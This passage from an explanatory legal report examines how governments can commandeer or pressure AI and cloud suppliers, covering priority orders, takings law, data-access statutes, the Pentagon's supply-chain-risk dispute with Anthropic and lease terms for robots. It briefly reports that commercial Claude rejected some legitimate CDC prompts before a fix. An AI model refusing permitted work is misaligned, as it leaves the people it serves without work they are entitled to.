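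Even a clear victory in court might come too late. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* eight weeks after Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills, and the companies got the same mills back. In eight weeks, officials in control of a data centre could copy every model in it. A court can order them to hand back the building and delete the copies, but it would be hard to prove that no copies remained.

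### A priority order for 40% of a cloud company's chips

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips. Civilian customers use 90,000 of them, half under contracts that reserve capacity and half on demand. The other 10,000 are idle. The Defense Department places a priority order for computing work that needs 40,000 chips.

The company uses the idle chips first and then takes 30,000 from its civilian customers, leaving them 60,000. If it shares the loss equally, each customer loses a third of its computing power. If it honours the reserved contracts in full, the on-demand customers drop from 45,000 chips to 15,000, a loss of two-thirds. A customer's loss therefore depends heavily on how the cloud company chooses to divide the shortage. The hypothetical warehouse with forty rented robots has no contract with the cloud company. Its robot company runs the model on demand, so plans for getting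 around a broken crate start to arrive late or not at all.

The cloud company itself may do rather well. The army pays its normal price, and the company was earning money from 90,000 chips and now earns it from all 100,000. The lost revenue that gives a supplier a reason to resist a shut-off largely disappears when the government buys the capacity. (If officials instead told the company to keep 40,000 chips free for future orders, they would be using the less tested allocation power, and the company might earn nothing from those chips while it waited.)

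The warehouse might first consider suing its robot company, or the robot company might sue the cloud company. Both suits would face 50 U.S.C. 4557, *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*. Under that section, nobody owes damages for an act or failure "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Defense Production Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. The word "indirectly" may protect the robot company too, although the government never sent it an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section among the few in the act that don't expire.

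The liability shield has worked in practice. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering about 90 jets late during the Vietnam War, when military production came first. A jury awarded the airline about $25 million. In 1976 an appeals court threw out the award and accepted that informal government requests for priority, like formal orders, could excuse delays.

But a supplier still has to show that the order caused the shortfall. In the example, the order accounts for 30,000 of the chips civilians lost. If the cloud company withdrew 40,000 and sold the extra 10,000 to a favoured customer, it would have no good excuse for withdrawing those 10,000. The law also protects the supplier only from damages and penalties, so the warehouse could probably stop paying for service it wasn't getting.

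The customers could sue the government instead. If they persuaded a judge that the order went beyond the act, they would get their service back but no money for the weeks they had lost. To get money, they would have to show that the government took their property.

### Who is paid?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Lawyers call such an acquisition a *taking*. The owner of a seized plant usually has a strong claim. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had run a coal mine for several months to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made it pay for losses that its management had caused. Customers have a much weaker claim, as *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) shows.

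Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at less than the market price. In 1917 the government requisitioned all the steel plate that Allegheny would make the following year and told the company not to fill Omnia's contract. Omnia asked for $990,000 in compensation. In 1923 the Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property but awarded Omnia nothing, because the government had appropriated the steel and only frustrated the contract.

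The International Paper Company won its case eight years later. It had leased the right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls to run its mill. The government requisitioned the electricity the power company could produce and diverted the mill's water to generate more, leaving the mill idle for most of 1918. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that this was a taking, because New York law treated the company's right to use that particular water as real property, and the government had used the water instead.

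General Motors won compensation in 1945 for the temporary loss of a Chicago warehouse. It had about six years left on its lease when the government took the building for a year, with an option to renew. The Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to the market rent of a working warehouse for that time, and that the cost of moving out was relevant to calculating the amount. The government also had to pay for fixtures it had destroyed, but not for lost profits or goodwill.

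An ordinary AI subscription most resembles Omnia's contract. The customer is promised future service from whatever chips the supplier chooses and has no particular chip of its own. Many subscriptions also let the supplier change or suspend the service. If the army claimed 40% of a cloud company's capacity, a court would probably hold that the government had bought computing time and only frustrated the customers' contracts.

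A customer that rents a dedicated group of chips has a better claim. If the government takes over that group, the customer could compare itself to International Paper, because it has lost the use of a specific thing that the government is now using. The analogy is imperfect because a renter of cloud hardware normally has no right to enter the building, and chips aren't real property. Leased robots are closer to the General Motors case. The warehouse possesses them for a fixed period, so if soldiers take them away, it has lost something that courts recognise as property. If an order to the fleet service merely leaves the robots idle, the warehouse's claim is more like the one in Omnia.

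It might also matter whether the government targeted the contract itself. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government might be liable to car dealers who lost their franchises during its rescue of General Motors and Chrysler, if it had coerced the manufacturers into ending those contracts. An order to cut off one named AI customer and give its capacity to an agency would resemble that case more than a general order for computing power would.

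A customer that wins such a case could still lose a lot of money. Under the General Motors rule, the hypothetical warehouse company that loses $900,000 for every day without its robots would receive roughly what it costs to rent them and would bear most of the lost business itself. The supplier's shield is also limited. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory orders asked the government to repay what they had spent settling veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court held that the shield protected them from liability but didn't require the government to reimburse them.

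### Compelled access to data

The government can obtain a customer's data from a supplier without an emergency. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators can use a warrant to get the content of communications from companies that store or process data for the public, and can get some other records with less than a warrant. The CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that this applies wherever the data is stored, as long as the provider has "possession, custody, or control" of it. An American cloud company must therefore hand over data it stores in Ireland if an American judge issues a valid warrant.

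A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand for a foreigner's data if complying would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. The act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt the data they store, so customers that hold their own encryption keys get some protection. In June 2025 a legal director at Microsoft France told French senators under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, but he said this had not happened.

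Investigators have already used warrants for AI prompts. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported on a case in which they sought a ChatGPT user's identity from OpenAI, using prompts he had described to an undercover agent. This was an ordinary criminal investigation of a particular suspect, and a judge had approved the warrant.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives intelligence agencies a broader power with less review of each target. Officials certify, for up to a year at a time, the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, and a special court reviews the certifications and the agencies' procedures. The agencies then choose targets without a warrant for each one. Targets must be non-Americans thought to be outside the United States. The agencies can order a provider to help in secret. The provider can challenge the order before the special court, but the target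 normally never learns of the order. The government reported almost 292,000 targets for 2024.

In 2024 Congress extended the duty to help with section 702 surveillance to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That probably covers data centres, and perhaps a company that services a robot fleet's servers. Congress renewed section 702 for only two years, but orders already in force can outlast a lapse. The public statistics don't show whether agencies have used section 702 to collect prompts or robot logs. Neither section 702 nor the CLOUD Act gives officials a general power to change how a model behaves.

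### China and the United Kingdom

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is much broader than any single American statute. When the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened, the standing committee of its legislature can order a full or partial mobilisation. Authorities can then requisition equipment, facilities and premises from any organisation or individual, which would include data centres and robots. They can also impose controls on whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks. They must return what they take and pay compensation for direct economic losses.

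China does not appear to have ordered a national mobilisation under this law, but its use of other emergency powers gives some idea of how requisition works in practice. In February 2020 officials in the city of Dali requisitioned a shipment of face masks bound for Chongqing, a larger city with many more coronavirus cases. After a public outcry, higher authorities reprimanded Dali, which had to return the masks, and local officials lost their posts. The episode shows that a local government could readily use such a power and that its superiors could reverse the decision within days.

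China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with law. Western governments often cite it as proof that any Chinese supplier must spy on request. The Chinese government and companies such as Huawei reply that the law doesn't require firms to break other countries' laws. The text gives companies no clear procedure for refusing, and Chinese courts don't independently check the security services. But there seems to be no published order under this law to a cloud or AI company, so outsiders can't tell how often officials use it or how companies respond. China can also control a model's behaviour without an emergency, because its ordinary rules on generative AI already restrict what public chatbots may produce.

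Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has similarly broad wording but more safeguards. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, including by disrupting communications. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations can provide for the requisition or confiscation of property "with or without compensation". They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down for violating human rights, including the right to property.

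No British government had used these emergency powers by the end of the pandemic, during which ministers relied on public health law and new legislation instead. The government has been more willing to use its non-emergency powers under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In early 2025, it reportedly issued a secret order under the Act requiring Apple to make encrypted cloud backups accessible to investigators. Apple responded that February by changing its service, withdrawing its strongest encryption option from British customers.

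British Steel is the clearest recent case of a British government taking command of private industry. In April 2025, ministers feared that the company's Chinese owner would let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go cold, which could have ruined the furnaces. Ministers recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and it passed a law that day allowing them to direct the company and to enter the site if the company refused.

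## Can a government gain control without seizing anything?

British ministers needed a new law before they could direct British Steel. A government that is a company's customer may not need one, because it can change what it buys and on what terms. A government can also acquire shares in the company, or grant favours and threaten to withdraw them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the fullest test so far of a government's power as a customer over an AI supplier. It began months before the June export order and was still in court in late November 2026.

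American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The most detailed account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The military used a version called Claude Gov, on looser terms than commercial customers get. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without a person directing them.

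In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

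The clause matters only where the law permits something that the supplier doesn't. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, American agencies can buy many kinds of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Human analysts couldn't read such records for millions of people, but an AI model might be able to. His objection to autonomous weapons was more practical, since he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to control them.

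### An ultimatum and a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government couldn't do without it. They made more sense as leverage, since either would have done Anthropic serious harm.

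Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth's announcement went far beyond what the military itself buys. Anthropic's main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, also sell services to the military. If they had taken the announcement literally and chosen the Pentagon over Anthropic, Anthropic might have been unable to serve any customers. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this broader part of the announcement.

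Hegseth later signed two formal *supply-chain-risk designations*, dated 3 March. Such a designation is a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified federal systems and contract work. He used two statutes, which led to two court cases with different results.

| Measure | Whom it covered | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Blocked by Lin |
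| Hegseth's announcement | Every company that sells to the military, in all its business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Suppliers to national security systems | Set aside by Lin |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin first blocked the measures before her on 26 March, so the wider ban had less than a month to take effect. In that time the Treasury and other agencies stopped using Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though its lawsuit gave it an incentive to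 overstate the harm.

Meanwhile, the government kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that justified the designation. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

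### Who could switch off the army's Claude?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. That would have left the Pentagon as exposed as the warehouse with forty leased robots. But Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it had no access to a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems. It couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An update meant replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each replacement before using it. The two exclusions were also only contractual promises, since Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see whether the military was breaking them.

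The Pentagon had therefore removed most of the powers that a supplier of a leased AI system normally keeps. Anthropic's main remaining power was over the next model. The government dropped its claim about sudden shutdowns and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin replied that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could do the same with an update.

A supplier can also limit what a model does without having any access to it, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them wherever it runs. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in Lin's record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. But a refusal could be much more serious in a missile-defence system than in an office. The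 second court gave this kind of restriction far more weight than Lin did.

### Why did two courts disagree?

The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges to section 4713 designations go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, while Anthropic could bring its other claims before Lin in California. The statutes also define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 covers similar acts by "any person", and its list ends with "otherwise manipulate".

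Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She read section 3252 as covering hidden attacks, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters didn't mention any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

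Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Anthropic had also received no proper chance to respond before the measures took effect. But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

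On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

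Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The different wording explains how Anthropic could win under one definition and lose under the other, but it doesn't explain the rest of the disagreement. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The appeals court found no causal connection, as the National Law Review explains, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of the company's advocacy and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. The courts were also reviewing different measures, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to justify Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Even so, they drew opposite conclusions about why the same officials acted in the same week.

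Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority also disagreed about procedure. Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had heard Anthropic's side first. The majority thought an earlier hearing wouldn't have affected his decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority also accepted his preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

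Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only hostile or deceptive acts. At the hearing in May she had said that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She warned that a contractor whose terms the Secretary dislikes would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

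The majority's reading has some support in the text, because people do speak of manipulating a machine without implying bad intent. But if "manipulate" covers every deliberate design choice, it's hard to see why Congress also mentioned sabotage. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying, or any application that installs updates, could now count as a risk. These are standard features of leased AI systems. The Defense Secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security, but the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to Hegseth on that question.

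Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, preferably before all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided on it as of the latest reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

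For now, Anthropic's loss matters more to its military business than its win. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government needed only one win to expose contractors who use Claude to legal risk.

### What is each side's best argument?

An army can't rely on a system whose supplier may decide which missions it supports. The Starlink cut-offs in Ukraine make this a reasonable worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two exclusions. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. Voters can also remove a government that misuses a weapon, but not the head of a software company.

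Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that a supplier that controls lawful military uses creates uncertainty even if it never intends sabotage.

The Pentagon could point to one incident in which an Anthropic executive, talking to another military supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company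 didn't object. But a general might wonder whether the company would object to a future operation.

Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon knew about both exclusions and could have bought another model. The Pentagon had accepted them for two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. A buyer can plan around a limit a supplier states openly. If the government punishes companies for stating limits, other suppliers may keep quiet about theirs, and the military will discover them only when a model refuses. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

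These arguments mostly don't conflict. The Pentagon could protect itself from a supplier's veto by ending the contract, and Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's right to do so. Products that other companies sell to the Pentagon with Claude inside them are harder to deal with, because ending Anthropic's contract wouldn't remove them. When the government raised this problem in court, Lin answered that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

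A rule requiring contractors to disclose their use of Claude and remove it from particular weapons would seem to meet the military need. But it would be slower than a complete ban, and the D.C. Circuit allowed Hegseth to give that delay more weight than the harm to Anthropic. When the court refused to suspend the supply chain risk designation in April, it described that harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court gave less attention to what other suppliers would learn from the case.

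(Legal scholars aren't all neutral here. Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the Defense Production Act informs the account above, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

### What did other AI companies accept?

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes", with conditions based largely on existing rules. The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

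The two companies' terms differ less than the dispute suggests, but the difference matters if the law or Pentagon policy changes. Anthropic's exclusion would have stayed in place after such a change. OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, but if a court read the contract differently, the Pentagon could loosen the limit on weapons by rewriting its own policy.

OpenAI also said that it would run the models from its own cloud with its own safety filters, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. By that account, it kept more technical control over the military's AI than Anthropic had. Amodei dismissed the filters as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. If the filters work, the Pentagon accepted much of the technical dependence on OpenAI that Michael had wrongly said it had on Claude Gov. That weakens the argument that the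 Pentagon's real concern was who controlled the off switch.

Other suppliers conceded more. xAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose on classified networks, and Google reportedly did the same in April. Google's agreement reportedly states that the models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of intent may help if officials want to behave well, but without a veto the supplier has little to enforce if they don't.

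In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the civilian government, proposed a similar clause. Suppliers would have to license their AI for any lawful government purpose, and their systems could not refuse a request because of the supplier's policies. This would extend the Pentagon's demand to tax offices and health agencies, where a model's mistakes could affect far more civilians.

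Such a clause applies only to what the government buys. A supplier could comply by training a separate version for officials, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But a small company might only be able to afford one model, and its private customers would then get the version the government required.

### Shares, golden shares and favours

A government that owns part of a company can influence it from the inside, but the size of its stake is a poor guide to how much control it has. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of support for the chip maker Intel into about 10% of the company's shares. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories. That right discourages Intel from selling the factories, but it doesn't let officials choose Intel's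 customers.

The events before the deal may show more about the government's influence than the deal's terms do. About two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The demand had no legal force, but Intel was waiting for government money and had good reason to want the president's approval.

The US government has much stronger rights over US Steel through a single *golden share*, a type of share that gives its holder special powers, usually vetoes, whatever its financial value. It received the share when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. Without the president's consent, US Steel can't move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants within agreed periods. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but dropped the plan after the administration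 reportedly threatened to use these powers.

A similar share in a cloud company could let a president block the closure of a data centre or the sale of a model abroad. The share would mostly give the government power to forbid things. The government would need unusually broad terms, or a separate legal power such as a priority order, to make the company serve the army before commercial customers.

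The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has counted 41 federal holdings in companies, so the Intel deal was not a one-off. The total doesn't measure how much control the government has gained, because a passive stake and a golden share each count as one holding.

Another proposal would have the government take 5% stakes in AI developers. Ordinary shares of that size would give it a small minority of the votes and no right to change a model or cut off a customer, but owning them could still affect the government's decisions. According to the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit cited reports that Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion. At that valuation, a 5% stake in that company alone would be worth more than $45 billion. A government that owned it might hesitate to disable the company's best models for three weeks, investigate the company, or help a competitor.

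Favours carry no formal control rights. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The deal gave officials no say in how either company was run, but it showed that the government could charge for a licence. Press reports in November 2026 described a White House role in the return of Nvidia's chief executive. Whatever that role was, it would not give officials a legal right to direct the company, though executives who owe them a favour may find a later request harder to refuse.

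The "national champions" plan raises the same problem. A national champion is a company that a government backs as its country's leader in an industry. Officials can withdraw the benefits of this status, even though it gives the government no right to command the company. A company that has built its business around public contracts, quick permits and favourable tariffs is in a similar position to the warehouse that sold its forklifts.

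The First Amendment limits some informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered claims that a New York regulator had pushed insurers to drop the gun-rights group because of its views. It held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. Lin relied on the case in her ruling for Anthropic. The decision offers much less protection if officials want something unrelated to speech, such as customer records, or if they never put the request in writing.

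### Which of these reach civilian customers?

| Method | What it lets the government do | Does it reach civilian customers? |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" clause | Use the AI it buys without the supplier's extra limits | Not directly |
| Section 4713 designation | Keep a supplier out of Pentagon systems and contract work | Yes, through contractors |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Nothing, since Lin blocked it | It could have reached all of them |
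| Intel stake | Vote, usually with the board | Not directly |
| US Steel golden share | Veto certain closures and moves | Yes, if they depend on a protected plant |
| 5% stakes in AI developers (proposed) | Cast a small minority of votes, on ordinary terms | Not directly |
| Favours and "national champion" status | Nothing by right | Yes, if the company changes its service to please officials |

The designation is the only method in the table with a proven legal route from military purchasing into other companies' use of AI. According to the National Law Review, the rule that applies it to contractors forbids them to use Claude "as part of the performance of the contract". MeriTalk reported in April that they may still use it for other work. The boundary is unclear, though, and the rule might cover an accounting tool that handles both military and civilian bills. Some contractors may decide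 that removing Claude everywhere is safer than working out where they can keep it.

Suppose the warehouse with forty rented robots stores army rations alongside groceries, and its fleet service runs on Claude. The warehouse would have to ask its robot company to use a different model for the rations. The robot company might find it cheaper to replace Claude for every warehouse it serves, including those that have never had a military contract. Managers at those warehouses would receive a notice about a software update and might never learn that a Pentagon designation caused it.

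## What do leases and cloud contracts protect against?

Standard contracts for leased AI systems give customers some protection against a careless supplier, but very little against a government order, such as one to stop a warehouse's robots or update their software without explanation.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, last updated its customer agreement on 1 June 2026 (AWS 2026). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use or build on its Claude models. OpenAI has updated its services agreement since the May 2025 version summarised below. Large customers often privately negotiate better terms than these standard ones.

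| | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-related reason to stop service | To comply with the law or with governments' "requests" | A reasonable belief that the law prohibits the service | When the law requires it |
| Notice | Immediate | Reasonable efforts to notify of a suspension | Reasonable efforts, or none if necessary |
| Money | Charges already incurred stay due | Charges already incurred stay due | Fees non-refundable, with exceptions |
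| Customer's lost profits | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions such as wilful misconduct |
| Most the supplier would pay | 12 months' fees for the affected service | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |

The AWS agreement has the broadest wording. It lets AWS close an account at once on a government's "request", so an official may not need a legal order, and a phone call could be enough. AWS sets a higher bar for customers' data, which it promises not to disclose to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it. It also promises to tell the customer about such an order unless it legally can't.

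AWS gives customers 30 days to retrieve their data after an ordinary termination. It doesn't promise this when a government requests the termination, so a customer could lose access to its old files, as Nayara did.

Anthropic can suspend a customer based on a reasonable belief about the law, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. A customer might have no claim against Anthropic even if a court later found the government's order unlawful. Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. If the same terms applied in June, they may help explain why Legion sued the government rather than Anthropic over the loss of Fable 5. Anthropic can also suspend service when one of its own vendors cuts it off, so a government order to a cloud company could cut off service to Anthropic's customers without anyone breaking a contract.

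A government may not need any of these clauses. AWS and Anthropic can both end their standard agreements for any reason with 30 days' notice, so an official only has to persuade them to drop a customer. The warehouse company without drivers in the earlier invented example needed 90 days to replace its robots and lost $900,000 a day while it waited. With 30 days' notice, it would still face 60 days of losses, or $54 million.

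### Does lease law protect a rented robot?

Boston Dynamics leases its four-legged inspection robot, Spot, under the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025). The company keeps ownership of the robot, and the customer must normally keep paying rent even if it is defective. If Boston Dynamics can't repair or replace a defective robot within 30 days, either side can end the lease, and the customer gets back any rent paid for the remaining time. But this exception covers defects in materials and workmanship, so it might not apply to a sound robot that stopped because of a government order.

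The customer also bears the risk of theft, damage or destruction "from any cause whatsoever" until it returns the robot, and must pay the replacement value if the robot is lost. If soldiers took a leased Spot, the customer might owe Boston Dynamics the price of a new one. Property insurance often excludes seizure by a government, so the customer might have to rely on the constitutional claim for compensation described earlier.

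Relay Robotics' *Terms of Service* (2023) allow the company, which rents out indoor delivery robots, to suspend service if it reasonably believes this is necessary to comply with the law or to "avoid or limit liability". A *force majeure* clause also excuses either side from obligations, except payment, that "governmental action" prevents it from meeting.

Prepayment increases the amount at risk. Locus Robotics, which rents robots to warehouses, says in AgriTechTomorrow (2025) that it requires a commitment of at least three years, paid in advance.

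American lease law does little to change this. Most of it is in Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state except Louisiana has adopted in some form. Section 2A-211 protects a customer from other people's claims to the leased goods, but only if the claim arose from something the lessor did or failed to do. If a robot company pledged its robots to a bank, and the bank took them from the warehouse leasing them after the company defaulted, the warehouse would have a good case. But an order to switch the robots off isn't a claim to them, and it doesn't normally arise from the company's conduct.

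Another section of Article 2A excuses a lessor that obeys a government. In New York's version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Excused Performance* (2014), late delivery or non-delivery is not a default if the cause was good-faith compliance with a foreign or domestic government order, even one that "later proves to be invalid". The lessor must notify its customers and, if it can still supply some of them, divide what it has fairly and reasonably. The rule resembles the Defense Production Act's liability shield, but it also covers orders unrelated to defence and orders from foreign governments.

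The excuse in section 2A-405 concerns delivery. A robot company that disabled robots already in a warehouse would have to argue that the excuse also covers failing to keep them running, or rely on a similar rule in general contract law. This limit gives the warehouse its best legal argument, although a force majeure clause like Relay's would probably defeat it.

Often a bank buys the robots that the customer has chosen and leases them to the customer, an arrangement called a *finance lease*. Section 2A-407 makes a business customer's duty to pay the bank unconditional once the customer has accepted the goods. Lawyers call this a "hell or high water" obligation, and parties can write one into other leases. The bank never promised that the robots would work, so it can collect rent even if all forty stop working. The warehouse can still pursue the manufacturer under any warranties the manufacturer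 gave.

None of this clearly covers the AI model that plans the robots' routes. A lease under Article 2A transfers the right to possess and use goods, which are movable things. The warehouse possesses the robots, but not the model or the chips that run it. If one contract covers both robots and software, a court may ask which part predominates. Amendments published in 2022, which many states have adopted, apply at least some lease rules to the goods in a mixed contract, but they don't make a remote model count as goods.

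In Germany, by contrast, the Federal Court of Justice held in 2006 that a contract to use software over a network is mainly a lease, even though the customer never possesses the software. A customer under United Robotics Group's *Lease and Service Conditions RaaS*, which cover both the robot and its services in one contract, might therefore get similar protection for both. Under German law, rent can fall automatically when a leased thing is defective, but the same court held in 2022 that a pandemic closure order did not make a rented shop defective. It left open the possibility of a smaller rent adjustment on other grounds.

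Later that year the court struck down a lease term that let a lessor remotely block the recharging of electric car batteries after it had ended the lease for cause. The customers owned their cars and leased only the batteries. The court found the term unfair to consumers, partly because they would have to go to court to regain the use of their cars. American law favors lessors more. Section 2A-525 lets a lessor make business equipment unusable after the customer defaults. Neither rule concerns a lessor acting on a government's orders.

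### One shut-off, clause by clause

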